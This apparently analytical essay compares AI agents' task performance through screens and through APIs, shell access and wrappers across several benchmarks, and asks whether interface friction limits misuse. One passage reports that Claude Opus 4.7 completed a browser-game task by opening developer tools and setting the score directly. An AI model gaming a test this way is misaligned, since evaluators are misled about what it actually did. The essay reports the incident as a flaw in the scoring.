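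By May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI reported that the same version completed The Last Ones, an office-network range, in six of ten. The difference could easily be chance, and the two ranges differ in more than their equipment, so these results don't show how much the industrial setting added to the difficulty.

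The first Mythos failure is therefore poor evidence that either a console or unfamiliar equipment holds agents back, because the model ran into trouble in the IT sections. The later successes show that neither made the task impossible in this simulation. The number of completed attempts doesn't show where the other seven stopped, or whether they would have succeeded with a better interface. To find out, an evaluator would have to start agents at the industrial stage and have them operate the same equipment through an operator's panel in some runs and a programmatic interface in others.

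## Has the gap narrowed as models have improved?

Most comparisons so far tested models at a single point in time, and newer models have since replaced many of them. Agents' scores on screen tasks have risen steeply, but friction is the difference between an agent's scores through a screen and through an API, so higher screen scores alone don't show that it has shrunk. Suppose one model completes 40% of tasks through a screen and 70% through an API, and its successor completes 60% and 90%. Friction is 30 points for both models, even though the successor is much better at using a screen.

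The gap can also be small for reasons unrelated to the interface. A model that can't do the work scores near zero with both interfaces, and on easy tasks both scores approach 100%. To show that human-built interfaces hinder newer models less, a study has to test successive models on both interfaces, using tasks hard enough for a gap to appear.

### Three Claude models in a code editor

The best evidence of this kind is about programming. In *Programming with Pixels*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) tested agents in the code editor VS Code on 15 kinds of work, including fixing reported bugs, writing database queries, copying a web page from a picture and changing the editor's settings. Each agent attempted 20 examples of each. In one condition it had only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. In the other, it could also edit files and run shell commands through function calls.

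| Model | Released | Screen only | With files and shell | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 10.5% | 45.5% | 35.0 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 17.7% | 49.4% | 31.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 22.3% | 50.7% | 28.4 points |

The paper's text gives 22.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 through the screen, which makes the final gap 27.8 points. With either figure, the gap shrank by about seven points in seven months. At that rate, it would close in the second half of 2027.

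The results for each kind of work make that forecast look unsafe. Two of the 15 account for all the narrowing.

| Kind of work | Gap, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gap, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a web page from a picture | 65.3 points | 26.2 points |
| Copying a chart from a picture | 71.2 points | 9.1 points |
| Average of the other 13 | 29.9 points | 30.0 points |

On the other 13, both scores rose by about five points, so the gap stayed the same.

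Unlike most of the tasks, the two exceptions are graded by how closely the copy resembles the original. This measure is loose enough that a text-only agent that never saw the pictures scored 40% on the web pages. An agent could therefore gain many points by learning to get its code into the file and look at the result, without becoming a reliable editor.

Short programming exercises are better evidence of friction, because the model could clearly solve them. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every function correctly when it could edit the file through calls, but only 17% through the screen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had completed 20% through the screen, so seven months of progress brought no improvement on this task. Aggarwal and Welleck describe agents that noticed a simple mistake, such as a wrongly indented line, but couldn't click and type in the right place to correct it.

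Two features of the study might exaggerate the gap. Agents had only 20 steps per task, which an agent uses up faster when one edit takes several clicks. But the pattern was the same when the researchers raised Claude Sonnet 4's limit to 250 steps on the bug-fixing tasks. The agent with file and shell access also kept its screen, so the study compares a screen alone with a screen plus commands. A separate harness that gave the same model only commands, along with any pictures the task required, scored 48.8%, so most of the advantage came from the commands.

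A small gap can be misleading because a model may do poorly with both interfaces. Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the weakest models, scored 1.1% through the screen and 8.9% with files and shell. Its gap of 7.8 points was much smaller than any Claude model's.

The 2025 version of *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck) reported that general computer-use agents could approach or even surpass specialised programming agents without hand-built tools. The 2026 version reports that the general agents often reach the specialists' level when they have file and shell access, but do far worse through the screen alone.

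### Are the newest agents as good through a screen?

Later comparisons found much smaller gaps. The two interfaces came within four points of each other in the four research competitions, and code beat the browser by only 2 to 3 points in the office work that Artificial Analysis tested. These studies used newer models but also different tasks, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models. Aggarwal and Welleck set out to isolate the models' effect by comparing successive generations of Gemini Flash in the competitions, but they report only one gap for each competition.

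Aggarwal and Welleck also cite a stronger result from ApprenticeBench, a test by the AI company NeoCognition. They say the strongest agents in that test succeeded at least as often through a GUI as through an API, but they don't give the figures.

*Fable 5.1超越人类却贵了2.5倍，NeoCognition给Agent进公司算了笔账* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal NetEase, describes the test. An agent joins a simulated construction company and processes suppliers' bills in Odoo, a real business program. It starts with a staff handbook, a software tutorial and six months of old bills, then handles 100 new ones. A supervisor guides it on each bill for the first month, then gives feedback only at the end of each month.

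Many of the rules are unwritten. Two expenses with the same description may belong under different cost codes because the company used them for different purposes, and the agent has to work this out from the old bills. Some bills have the wrong units or come from a supplier whose insurance has expired. Two professionals with more than 30 years of combined experience checked that all 100 cases were realistic and could be solved from the available information.

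| Who did the work | Bills passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% |
| Best human tester | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 18% |

This design makes ApprenticeBench a realistic test of a whole job but an imprecise measure of interface friction. Much of the work, such as interpreting a policy or deciding what to ask a supplier, is the same through either interface. With 100 bills and a pass rate around 70%, two independent runs would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Using the same bills for both interfaces would reduce this noise, but an agent that misunderstands a rule early on may fail many later bills for the same reason, which increases it.

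The result may also hold only for the best models. Fable 5.1 passed twice as many bills as Opus 5, although the two are only two points apart on Artificial Analysis's general index. 网易 suggests that small weaknesses accumulate over the job, because an agent that is clumsy with the software can't find the right old bills, so it learns the company's rules badly and gets later bills wrong. If so, a difficult interface could hurt a weaker model much more than a strong one, and "as good through a screen" would be true of Fable 5.1 but not of the cheaper models that many companies use.

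### Two versions of OSWorld

The rise in scores on screen-based tasks is easier to document. When OSWorld came out in 2024, the best model completed about 12% of its tasks. According to Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.0, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026), the company's Agent S was the first agent to match human performance, in December 2025. It scored 72.6% against 72.36% for people, a difference of less than one task on a benchmark of 369. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 83.5%, and by September 2026 the highest reported score on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, was 86.1%.

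Scores that high leave little room to measure further progress. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has much longer tasks. The best full pass rate at launch was 20.6%, by Opus 4.8. The same model scored 83.5% on the earlier version, so the drop reflects harder tasks.

In August 2026, Simular reported a partial score of 73% on OSWorld 2.0 for its agent Sai, up about 18 points from Opus 4.8's 54.8%. Comparing Sai's score with the launch result, which is less than a third as high, overstates progress because the launch result is not a partial score.

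A partial-credit score can't be converted into a full pass rate without the results for each task. An agent that gets 90% of every task right scores 90% but completes no tasks. Another agent that completes 90% of the tasks and earns no credit on the rest also scores 90%, and it would be far more useful for unattended work.

Nor do these scores measure screen skill alone. Sai writes and runs code as well as using the screen, and Simular, which sells it, credits this for part of its result. One OSWorld 2.0 task is the game built into the Chrome browser, in which a dinosaur has to jump over obstacles. It seems a good test of quick reactions through a screen, but none of the three agents that Simular describes won by pressing keys in response to screenshots:

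- Sai wrote a program that watched the screen and made the dinosaur jump. It ran for 93 seconds and made 96 clean jumps.
- GPT-5.6 Sol had the same idea, but typed its program into a terminal through the keyboard and rewrote it five times.
- Claude Opus 4.7 opened the browser's developer tools and changed the score to 150.

All three received full marks. The graders have since changed the rules so that any run that opens the developer tools scores zero. Results from before and after that change aren't strictly comparable.

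Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that agents mostly avoid the interface and use large amounts of computation to work around clicks. It says older benchmarks made agents look more capable than they were because the screens were mostly static and came with clean text descriptions, unlike the messy interfaces of ordinary software. It calls larger models and more tokens a dead end.

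That July 2026 verdict looks too strong given the ApprenticeBench results released two months later. Astra and Fable 5.1 both passed more bills than any human tester in a real business program. But the complaint about workarounds is a fair criticism of the scores. If agents gain points by writing programs, their rising scores show that they are getting better at using a computer by any available means, but are little evidence that the screen has become easier for them to use.

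### Specialist software

Agents do much worse in some professional programs than in office work. On Workflow-GYM, a June 2026 benchmark of specialist software, the score was about 30%. A test in KiCad, a program for designing electronic circuits, gave a lower score of 16%, or 4 of 25 tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%, so the two results are compatible.

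KiCad has several linked editors and many keyboard shortcuts. A program can grade the result by checking whether the circuit diagram has the right components and wiring. Snorkel AI built the test around KiCad because it requires expertise, long planning and fluency with the interface at the same time. That makes the test realistic, but a failure could come from a weakness in any of the three.

One way to separate them is to give the same model a programmatic interface and see how many failures disappear. The programming study did this for several kinds of specialist work. In the table below, the last column is the rise in score divided by the screen agent's failure rate. On security puzzles, for example, the screen agent failed 80% of the tasks. File and shell access raised the score by 76.7 points, a net reduction in failures of 96%.

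| Work by Claude Sonnet 4 | Screen only | With files and shell | Screen failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short functions | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Security puzzles | 20.0% | 96.7% | 96% |
| Bugs in Python projects | 5.0% | 28.3% | 25% |
| Database queries | 0% | 18.3% | 18% |
| Formal proofs | 0% | 16.7% | 17% |

All five screen scores are low, but the scores alone don't show which ones a better interface would raise. The model could already solve nearly all the security puzzles and was held back by the screen. A better interface helped a little with the proofs, but five in six still failed because the model either lacked the skill or ran out of steps. Newer models would score differently, but a KiCad score of 4 in 25 still doesn't show how much of the failure is due to the interface.

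Evidence from similar software suggests that the interface is part of the problem. In the 440-task comparison, the best command-line agent, which used a newer model, beat the best screen agent on engineering and 3D design but still failed about a third of those tasks. The agent that made the misshapen metal bracket in OSWorld 2.0 probably had more trouble designing the part than clicking the right controls.

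Knowing what a program can do is also a kind of expertise. Aggarwal and Welleck asked Claude to reorganise code in VS Code, for instance by renaming something everywhere it appeared, which the editor has a command for. There were only four such tasks. Claude completed one without being told which tools to use, and three when told exactly which ones. But on the rest of the benchmark, the researchers saw no successful use of the editor's debuggers or profilers, even when they told agents to use them.

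Errors of reading and reasoning can also occur in the same task. Simular describes an OSWorld 2.0 task in which the agent has to book the vaccinations that a patient still needs. GPT-5.6 Sol read the record on screen and typed the patient's name as "Jennifer" four times, although it was spelled "Jeniffer". An agent that copied the text from the file wouldn't have made that mistake. Opus 4.7 counted three doses of hepatitis B vaccine and marked the course complete, but the patient needed another dose because the third had been given too early. It came 110 days after the first dose and 40 days after the second, and the rules required at least 16 weeks (112 days) and eight weeks (56 days). Opus had the dates, so a better interface wouldn't have helped unless it also checked them against the rules.

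The specialist results may also be out of date. The Workflow-GYM score predates GPT-6 Astra, and ApprenticeBench shows how much a newer model can change the outcome. A retest would be more informative if the new model attempted the same circuits through the program's windows and, separately, through a scripting interface. If the model passed with scripts and failed with windows, the cause would be the interface. If it failed both ways, the evaluators could split the work into short stages, each starting from a correct partial design. Success on these stages would suggest that the length of the full task was the problem, while continued failure would suggest that the model lacked expertise.

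### What improved computer use?

Aggarwal and Welleck attribute the progress of the past two years to three changes in how developers train and run these agents. The first was training data for grounding, the task of locating the right control on the screen. Early computer-use agents couldn't click precisely, so researchers drew numbered labels over the controls and let the model choose a number, or had a second model find the target. Current models write the click coordinates as text.

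Developers can produce the training examples for this automatically, because software already has the position of everything it draws. In the spreadsheet example, a program could take a screenshot, look up the position of cell B7, and save the picture with the question "Where is B7?" and the answer (734, 512). It could then resize the window or open another workbook and repeat the process thousands of times.

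The second change was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that succeeded more likely. This requires many tasks that a computer can set up and grade. For the expenses task, the training software would open a fresh copy of the workbook, let the agent work, then check the saved file for the right formula in B7. Automated pipelines now generate such tasks, with their starting states and checks, for many programs. Grounding data teaches a model to click the right cell, and reinforcement learning can also teach it to save the file and recover from an unexpected dialog.

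The method works best where a program can easily check the outcome. That may be one reason agents have improved so much on tasks like OSWorld's, which are also graded by programs. It also suggests that agents could improve quickly at circuit design if developers trained them on it, since a program can check the wiring.

These explanations are plausible, but Aggarwal and Welleck offer them as a history of the field and ran no experiments to measure what each change contributed. Models' general reasoning and vision also improved over the same period. Their older programming study provides some evidence that learning to operate a screen isn't enough on its own. Qwen3-VL, an open model trained to use interfaces, completed 55% of the VS Code settings tasks, close to Claude Sonnet 4's 57%, but across all 15 kinds of work it scored 7.7% and Claude scored 22.3%. GUI-Owl, another model trained to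 use screens, completed 30% of the settings tasks and 15% of a mixed set of engineering tasks, but scored zero on the other 13 kinds of work.

The third change was speed. Developers can reward a model for finishing sooner or with less reasoning, run it on faster chips, or use a harness that combines quick actions with slower planning. These improvements make it more practical for agents to use a screen, especially when its contents are moving, but many also speed up agents that use an API.

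In the price-list example, the agent that changed one cell at a time needed 82 requests of about 10 seconds each, and the script needed three. If the model's response time fell from 8 seconds to 4, editing on screen would take about 8 minutes instead of nearly 14, and the script would take 18 seconds instead of 30. Editing on screen would still take 27 times as long, because the number of requests would be the same.

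## How easily can a wrapper remove the friction?

A faster model shortens each request, but a script like the one in the price-list example avoids most of the requests, and the same model can write it. The script needs access to the file, though. For most wrappers, the code is often easy to write, and getting the access it needs is harder.

### Five routes and what each one needs

| Route | Access it needs | What can block it |
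|---|---|---|
| Calling an existing API | Documentation and usually an account or key | The vendor left out the function, or an administrator won't issue a key |
| Reading the accessibility tree or page source | Permission from the operating system, or control of the browser | The program draws its controls as a picture or leaves them unlabelled |
| Scripting the mouse and keyboard | Permission to send input to a live screen | A changed layout, or a person using the same mouse |
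| Editing the program's files | Permission to read and write them, and a format that code can parse | Encrypted or undocumented files, or data on somebody else's server |
| Generating a command-line wrapper | Source code, a scripting interface or a readable file format, and the right to run extra software | A closed program that offers none of these |

Reusing an existing interface takes the least work, but it may lack functions the agent needs. Yan and colleagues gave agents tools for ten applications, mostly through MCP servers that other people had already written. When agents could use only these tools, missing functions caused nearly half of their failures.

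Scripting the mouse and keyboard changes the least. The program still receives clicks and keystrokes, but the model writes a short script that sends many of them and reacts to the results. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra recording a tour of a website this way. Its script clicked seven links in turn and, after each click, read the page's source to check that the right section was active, all without another request to the model. A batch of actions fixed in advance can't react to such checks. However, a script that has only screenshots can't easily tell whether a button is enabled or what a text field contains, so it may have to query the model again. The accessibility tree or the page source supplies those facts as text.

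An agent can bypass a program's window by editing its files. In StateAct, a code-first harness built by Yang and colleagues, the agent searches the disk for where an application stores its data and edits it there. For one calendar task, it wrote the calendar file directly and used the screen only to check that the events appeared. But the agent can change the wrong copy. In another calendar task, the harness's checker found only 8 of 14 events in the calendar's own store, although the file in the Downloads folder was complete.

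CLI-Anything, which produced the incomplete commands in the 440-task comparison, generates whole wrappers. The paper *CLI-Anything* (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026) describes the procedure. The builder finds the engine behind the graphical interface, matches menu actions to the engine's functions and works out the file format. The builder then writes commands that change the project, and calls the real program to render or export the result.

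Blender is well suited to a wrapper because it already has a Python interface that reaches the same objects as its menus. The wrapper, which has 53 public commands, keeps the scene in a text file so that the agent can inspect it and undo changes. It then turns that file into a Python script and runs Blender without a window. The card game Slay the Spire II was harder because it had no ready interface like this. Its wrapper needed a modification that runs inside the game, reads the game's private data and, for some actions, triggers its on-screen buttons. Someone who could only see the game through a remote screen couldn't have built this wrapper.

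### How much does a second route add?

Yang, Fan and Huang do not report task scores with and without their wrappers, but other researchers have measured the effect of giving agents programmatic routes. In *CoAct-1*, Song, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested a system in which a planner, OpenAI's o3, gave each subtask either to a model that used the screen or to one that wrote scripts. On OSWorld, the system completed 50.7% of tasks with only the screen, 35.7% with only code and 60.8% with both. The tasks it completed with only code took 1.14 steps on average, compared with about 11 steps per task through the screen.

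Planning may have helped the system more than code did, though. The same screen model scored 31.4% working alone with a 100-step limit. If the screen-only version of CoAct-1 kept the planner, as it seems to have, planning added about 19 points and code another 10.

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 158 tools in addition to the screen. With a limit of 50 steps, the share of OSWorld tasks completed, averaged over three runs, rose from 12.8% to 25.2% for o3 and from 13.3% to 27.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It rose only from 40.1% to 43.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet, which was much better at using the screen.

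Jia and colleagues based some of the tools on the test's own tasks. They had o3 write code for every OSWorld task and turned 72 working solutions into candidate tools. At least two reviewers then checked each candidate and discarded those that suited only one task. The remaining tools probably still fit these tasks better than tools written by someone who had never seen the tasks.

More tools can also make an agent worse. The harness normally showed only the tools for the current application. When it showed Gemini all 158, accuracy under a 15-step limit fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. According to *ToolCUA* (2026), agents also often can't tell when to switch from the screen to a tool. A model trained to make that choice scored 3.9 percentage points higher with tools than with the screen alone.

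In the broadest test, from October 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues ran eight unchanged models on the 82 OSWorld 2.0 tasks that need no internet access. In the baseline, the models worked through the screen and could send several actions at once. In the full OpenGCUA setting, they wrote programs that mixed clicks with shell commands. They also chose when to request a screenshot and kept a record of unfinished work.

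| Model | Partial score | Full pass rate | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1 → 75.7 | 36.6% → 46.3% | 102 → 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7 → 70.1 | 29.3% → 36.6% | 103 → 61 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50.1 → 67.0 | 22.0% → 31.7% | 167 → 101 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9 → 64.0 | 17.1% → 28.9% | 128 → 57 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.7 → 59.2 | 15.9% → 22.0% | 160 → 82 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 38.9 → 60.5 | 14.2% → 27.6% | 232 → 86 |
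| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6 → 64.9 | 14.6% → 29.3% | 191 → 76 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0 → 57.7 | 8.5% → 26.8% | 167 → 85 |

On average, the partial score rose from 45.3 to 64.9, the full pass rate rose from 19.8% to 31.2%, and steps fell by 53%. As with the tools in OSWorld-MCP, the models that did worst when using the screen tended to gain most. The gap between the best and worst partial scores shrank from 39 points to 18.

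For three of the models, the paper also gives partial scores for intermediate settings, which show where the gain came from.

| Model | Screen only | Screen and shell commands | Programs that mix both | Full setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9 | 57.2 | 62.4 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0 | 50.9 | 56.7 | 57.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6 | 55.8 | 63.2 | 64.9 |

These are selected runs, so a difference of a point or two means little. But access to a shell accounts for 60% to 77% of each model's gain. A shell is about the easiest thing to add, since every desktop operating system already has one and developers don't have to write a wrapper for each application.

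A shell helps much less as a replacement for the screen. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 only a shell, its partial score on OSWorld 2.0 was 45.9, compared with 54.8 in the screenshot-based reference harness. In StateAct, which works mainly through code but can pass subtasks to a screen operator, the same model scored 61.6. Its full pass rate rose from 20.6% to 26.9%, or about seven more tasks out of 108, and chance could explain part of a difference that small. On the shorter tasks of OSWorld-Verified, the full pass rate rose only from 77.3% to 78.4%. Gains were larger on phone tasks, with the partial score rising from 69.0 to 81.9 on AndroidWorld and from 51.3 to 70.1 on MobileWorld.

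In the same paper, SFR-CUA, a screen-using model with 31 billion parameters, has a partial score of 7.6 on OSWorld 2.0, while "StateAct (SFR-CUA)" scores 43.2. The 36-point gap doesn't measure an improvement in SFR-CUA, because Claude Opus 4.8 is in charge of the second system and SFR-CUA only carries out the subtasks that need a screen. Opus scores 54.8 in the reference harness without StateAct or SFR-CUA, so the combination did worse than Opus alone.

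### The largest gap, and why to discount it

*ASIL* reports a far larger difference than any of these. Its agents receive a structured description of the program's state and reply with actions such as "set this value". On 380 tasks in 15 applications, GPT-5.4 completed 81.6% this way and 6.6% through the screen.

The agents using ASIL also received hints drawn from the grading rules, and the screen agents didn't. The hints can't explain much of the gap, because GPT-5.4 passed 29 of 30 tasks with them and 26 without. The screen score is more doubtful. Through the screen, GPT-5.4 passed 59% of the tasks in the 440-task comparison and 75% in the OpenComputer test, but here it passed only 15% even on 60 easier tasks, chosen to be roughly as hard as OSWorld's. Either these tasks are unusually awkward to do through the screen, or the screen harness worked poorly with GPT-5.4.

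Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better through the same screen, completing 26.6% of all tasks and 53.3% of the easier ones. Its reported score with ASIL is 81.2%, which is probably an average that includes partial credit, because no whole number of tasks out of 380 gives that percentage. If so, the comparable screen score is 30.3%, and the gap is about 51 points. That is still very large, but it is 24 points smaller than GPT-5.4's gap on the same tasks.

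### Screen benchmarks without a screen

Agents already need no purpose-built wrapper for many tasks that supposedly require using the screen. In May 2026, *Towards Universal Digital Agents* reported how two coding agents performed on the OSWorld-Verified tasks with no added software for controlling the screen.

| Model | Command line | Command line, after an audit | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, in Codex | 54.0% | 71.8% | 78.7% |
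| Claude Opus 4.7, in Claude Code | 49.9% | 68.5% | 78.0% |

The size of the remaining gap depends on the audit, which raised the command-line scores by about 18 points. The screen runs had no such audit. If graders wrongly failed some of those runs too, the true gap is wider than the 7 to 10 points found after the audit.

Even by the lower figures, current agents can work out for themselves how to bypass the screen in about half of these tasks. That ability is fairly new. The 72 working solutions that o3 wrote for Jia and colleagues covered about a fifth of the original OSWorld tasks, and the script-writing part of CoAct-1 solved 36% on its own.

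### Where wrappers stop working

Missing functions are a common obstacle, but a person or model with enough access can often add them. GPT-5.5 did this when it repaired the commands in the 440-task comparison. Other obstacles are harder to remove.

Some programs draw their whole interface as a single image, so the accessibility tree lists little or nothing. Web versions of office software draw much of the document this way. The extreme case is a remote desktop, where the agent's computer receives video of a program that runs, with all its files, on another machine. The agent can still script the mouse and keyboard, but the other routes require access to that machine or to a service behind it.

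Permissions can block a wrapper even when the program is open. An employer may forbid extra software, or an account may let a clerk view records through the usual window but not query the database. On an ordinary computer, the agent also shares the mouse and keyboard with the user. The harness that Zhou, Li and colleagues are developing for real machines therefore acts on controls in background windows when it can, and asks the user before taking over the foreground. The agent also has to capture the right window. On one shopping task that needed an Amazon page, Qwen3.8-Max captured the Taobao page in front of it, while GPT-6 Astra captured the Amazon page directly.

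Wrappers also need upkeep, because programs change. Recent versions of Blender use a different internal name for one rendering engine, so the wrapper has to handle both names. The game modification is more fragile because it depends on private code in the game, which the game's developers can rename in any update without notice. Jia and colleagues couldn't provide tools for the image editor GIMP or the mail program Thunderbird because of the software versions in OSWorld.

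The last difficulty is that an agent working through commands may not see what it has made. Yang, Fan and Huang warn that a program can finish without an error and still produce no useful output. A person would notice a blank picture at once, but an agent may learn only that the export succeeded, unless the wrapper checks the file or shows it a preview. At the time of their paper, only five of the project's wrappers had previews.

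Seeing the picture isn't always enough for an agent to edit it. *ASIL* includes 24 hard photo-editing tasks in GIMP, and GPT-5.4 fully completed none of them. On a separate set of 44 GIMP tasks, adding a screenshot at every step barely changed the average score (44.1 without, 43.7 with). The agent had no action for working on something it could recognise only by looking, such as one person in a photograph.

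StateAct's results also suggest that the remaining screen work matters more than its share of the steps would indicate. With Claude as its screen operator, the system used the screen in 28 of 108 tasks, yet replacing Claude with SFR-CUA lowered the average partial score by 18 points. If the loss had come from those 28 tasks alone, their scores would have had to fall by an average of 71 points. More likely, the weaker operator also lowered scores on other tasks, or the two runs differed in some other way.

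### What a wrapper costs, and who writes it

The published accounts report parts of the work of building a wrapper, but not the total. At the low end, *ASIL* describes a single GPT-5.4 call that took 24.8 seconds to turn a 97-line description of the API of Gitea, a program for hosting code, into a small wrapper. The wrapper passed all six trial checks, but it offered only one view of the program and two actions. A person had to review the description first, and people still had to find a way into an application and build any special connection to it.

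Reviewing tools takes longer than generating them. Jia and colleagues had at least two experienced people review each of 264 candidate tools, and kept 158. If each person spent ten minutes on each tool, which is only a guess, the reviews would take at least 88 hours, or about 13 for each of the seven applications covered.

Based on this evidence, building a wrapper for a well-documented program with a scripting interface probably costs a few dollars to a few tens of dollars in model fees and takes a person between several hours and a few days, most of it spent checking. A closed program like the card game would take longer because the builder first has to learn how it works internally.

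Whether a wrapper saves money depends on how often agents use it. If a developer takes eight hours to build one at $60 an hour, it costs $480. In the office tests described earlier, using code saved about $1.96 per attempt for Claude Opus 5.5 and 8 cents for GPT-6.1 Terra. The wrapper would therefore pay for itself after about 245 attempts with Opus but about 6,000 with Terra, before counting upkeep or any gain in accuracy. As models become cheaper, speed and accuracy will become stronger reasons to build a lasting wrapper than savings on fees.

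For a single task, an agent can write a throwaway script instead, and current agents do this routinely. The eight models in the OpenGCUA test wrote programs at every step but produced 27% fewer tokens on average than when they sent clicks. Astra, however, produced about as many tokens as it did with clicks, even though it took a third as many steps. According to Zhou, Li and colleagues, OpenAI's guide now recommends that models operate a computer by writing short programs, whereas it used to rely mainly on a tool for mouse and keyboard actions.

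Agents are also the main users of ready-made wrappers. CLI-Anything's online catalogue listed 65 of the project's wrappers and 18 command-line tools from other developers, and agents made 87.8% of the calls to it. Those calls include searches and installs, so they don't show how often agents finished a task with the wrappers.

### Interfaces redesigned for agents

A vendor could make many wrappers unnecessary by designing an interface for agents. *ASIL* proposes four requirements for such an interface: it should expose relevant information that isn't on the screen, offer actions that correspond to a purpose rather than a mouse movement, keep the same names for things when the layout changes, and let agents build long tasks from a few actions. In the spreadsheet example, the agent would ask for the contents of cell B7, including any formula, and set a new formula by naming the cell.

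An API that covers every function may still fall well short of this. LibreOffice, a free office suite, has a full automation interface called UNO. On 60 LibreOffice tasks, with no hints for either interface, the same models scored 28 to 38 points higher with ASIL's smaller set of actions than with UNO. But on 20 tasks in the diagram program draw.io, which already had an MCP interface, GPT-5.4 did no better with ASIL and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse. The gain from redesign therefore depends on how awkward the existing API is. It may also appear mainly as lower cost, as it did in the study by Wu and colleagues.

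A simpler interface can also let a much smaller model do the work. Qwen3.5-2B, with about two billion parameters, scored 58.0 on the 380 tasks through ASIL before special training and 74.4 after. The hints raised both scores, but even the lower one is about twice what Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored through the screen.

Vendors could instead improve the graphical interface. The redesigned screens that Liu and colleagues tested helped small models, and clearer labels and steadier layouts would presumably help people too. Yang, Fan and Huang prefer to give the same program two interfaces, a graphical one for people and commands for agents. Each interface then suits its users better, but the vendor has to keep both up to date, and a function added to the graphical interface first won't be available as a command until someone adds it there too.

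Either kind of redesign needs a developer who still maintains the program and wants agents to use it. Many of the old consoles and specialist tools that would benefit most from a better interface have no such developer, so their owners will have to either pay for a wrapper or wait for agents that can work with the existing screen.

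## Can interface friction serve as a safeguard?

Some of the software that agents find hardest to use runs banks and factories, where misuse could do great harm. An owner might reasonably prefer to leave such a system hard to use, because a console that the owner's agent can't operate should also stop a criminal's agent.

### Old software and missing manuals

This argument is most convincing for software that outsiders know nothing about, such as a mainframe application whose codes appear only in a private manual. Building a wrapper for a closed program also takes time, and an attacker with other targets may not bother.

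But the protection comes from secrecy more than from the screen. An agent with a stolen manual could type the codes as easily as a clerk. The effort of building a wrapper also protects a program only until somebody builds one. Other people can then copy it with almost no work, as they already do with the wrappers in CLI-Anything's public catalogue.

Attackers don't have to use the operator's panel. The agents in *PLCBench* disrupted industrial processes without using one. A confusing panel can therefore protect a controller only if its owner also blocks every other way in.

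Friction burdens defenders too. A bank that wants agents to look for suspicious transfers has to get them through the same screens. But the bank has the manual and the right to install software, so it can build a private wrapper while outsiders still have to use the console. In that situation, friction does favour the defender. The wrapper is also another way into the system, so the bank has to control who can use it.

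### How long does extra cost deter anyone?

The extra cost of working through a screen should matter most to people who want to repeat an action thousands of times, such as creating fake accounts. But it deters only uses worth more than the cost of running them with code and less than the cost of running them through a screen. For the office tasks described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 per attempt with code and $2.90 through the browser. Similar costs would deter misuse worth $2 per attempt, but not misuse worth $5.

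Falling prices erode this protection. Suppose a task costs *c* through an API today and *k* × *c* through a screen, and the price of a given level of performance halves every *h* months. After *t* months, the screen cost is

k × c × 2^(−t/h)

This equals *c*, today's API cost, when t = h × log₂(k). The table lists the number of months for three cost ratios from earlier tests.

| Cost ratio *k* | Price halves every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
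|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (office work, GPT-6.1 Terra) | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 3.1 (office work, Claude Opus 5.5) | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 45 (Reflex's records task) | 16 | 33 | 66 |

The halving times are assumptions, and real prices may fall unevenly. The API also gets cheaper, so using the screen still costs *k* times as much at any given moment. That lasting ratio may push attackers towards easier targets, but it won't stop someone who can afford to attack through an API today, because using the screen will eventually cost no more than the API does now.

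People working at a large scale can often recover the cost of bypassing the screen much sooner. In the earlier example, a wrapper cost $480 to build and saved about $1.96 per attempt. Using the screen is cheaper for 100 attempts, where it adds $196, but for 10,000 attempts it adds $19,600, while building the wrapper adds less than five cents per attempt. Extra cost is therefore a weak deterrent against the large-scale misuse it is supposed to prevent, unless the attacker can't get the access a wrapper needs.

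### When does slowness help?

Two accidents not caused by AI show when a slower interface would limit the damage. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) uses both to argue that severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. An agent placing one order every ten seconds through a screen would have sent 270 in that time, and the firm could have stopped it after losing a tiny fraction of that amount.

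Slowing an agent down limits harm that takes many actions, but does little against one action with wide effects. In 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. A slow agent could have released it as easily as a fast one.

An attacker can also run more agents. At the speeds in Reflex's test, one agent could do about 3.6 tasks an hour through the screen and 183 through the API, so fifty-one screen agents would match one API agent. If the owner instead limited the account to four tasks an hour, that limit would apply to all the agents using it, through either interface.

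Screens also no longer slow agents to a human pace. The fastest agents now finish short desktop tasks sooner than people do, so forcing an intruding agent to use a screen gives defenders no more time than they would have against a human. A defender's own agent will also respond more slowly if it has to read alarms from a screen.

### Can people see what the agent is doing?

An employee watching an agent fill in a payment form can notice a wrong amount and stop the agent before it presses "Send". An API call might make the same payment in a fraction of a second, with nothing on the screen. For occasional, important actions, the slower, visible form has an advantage.

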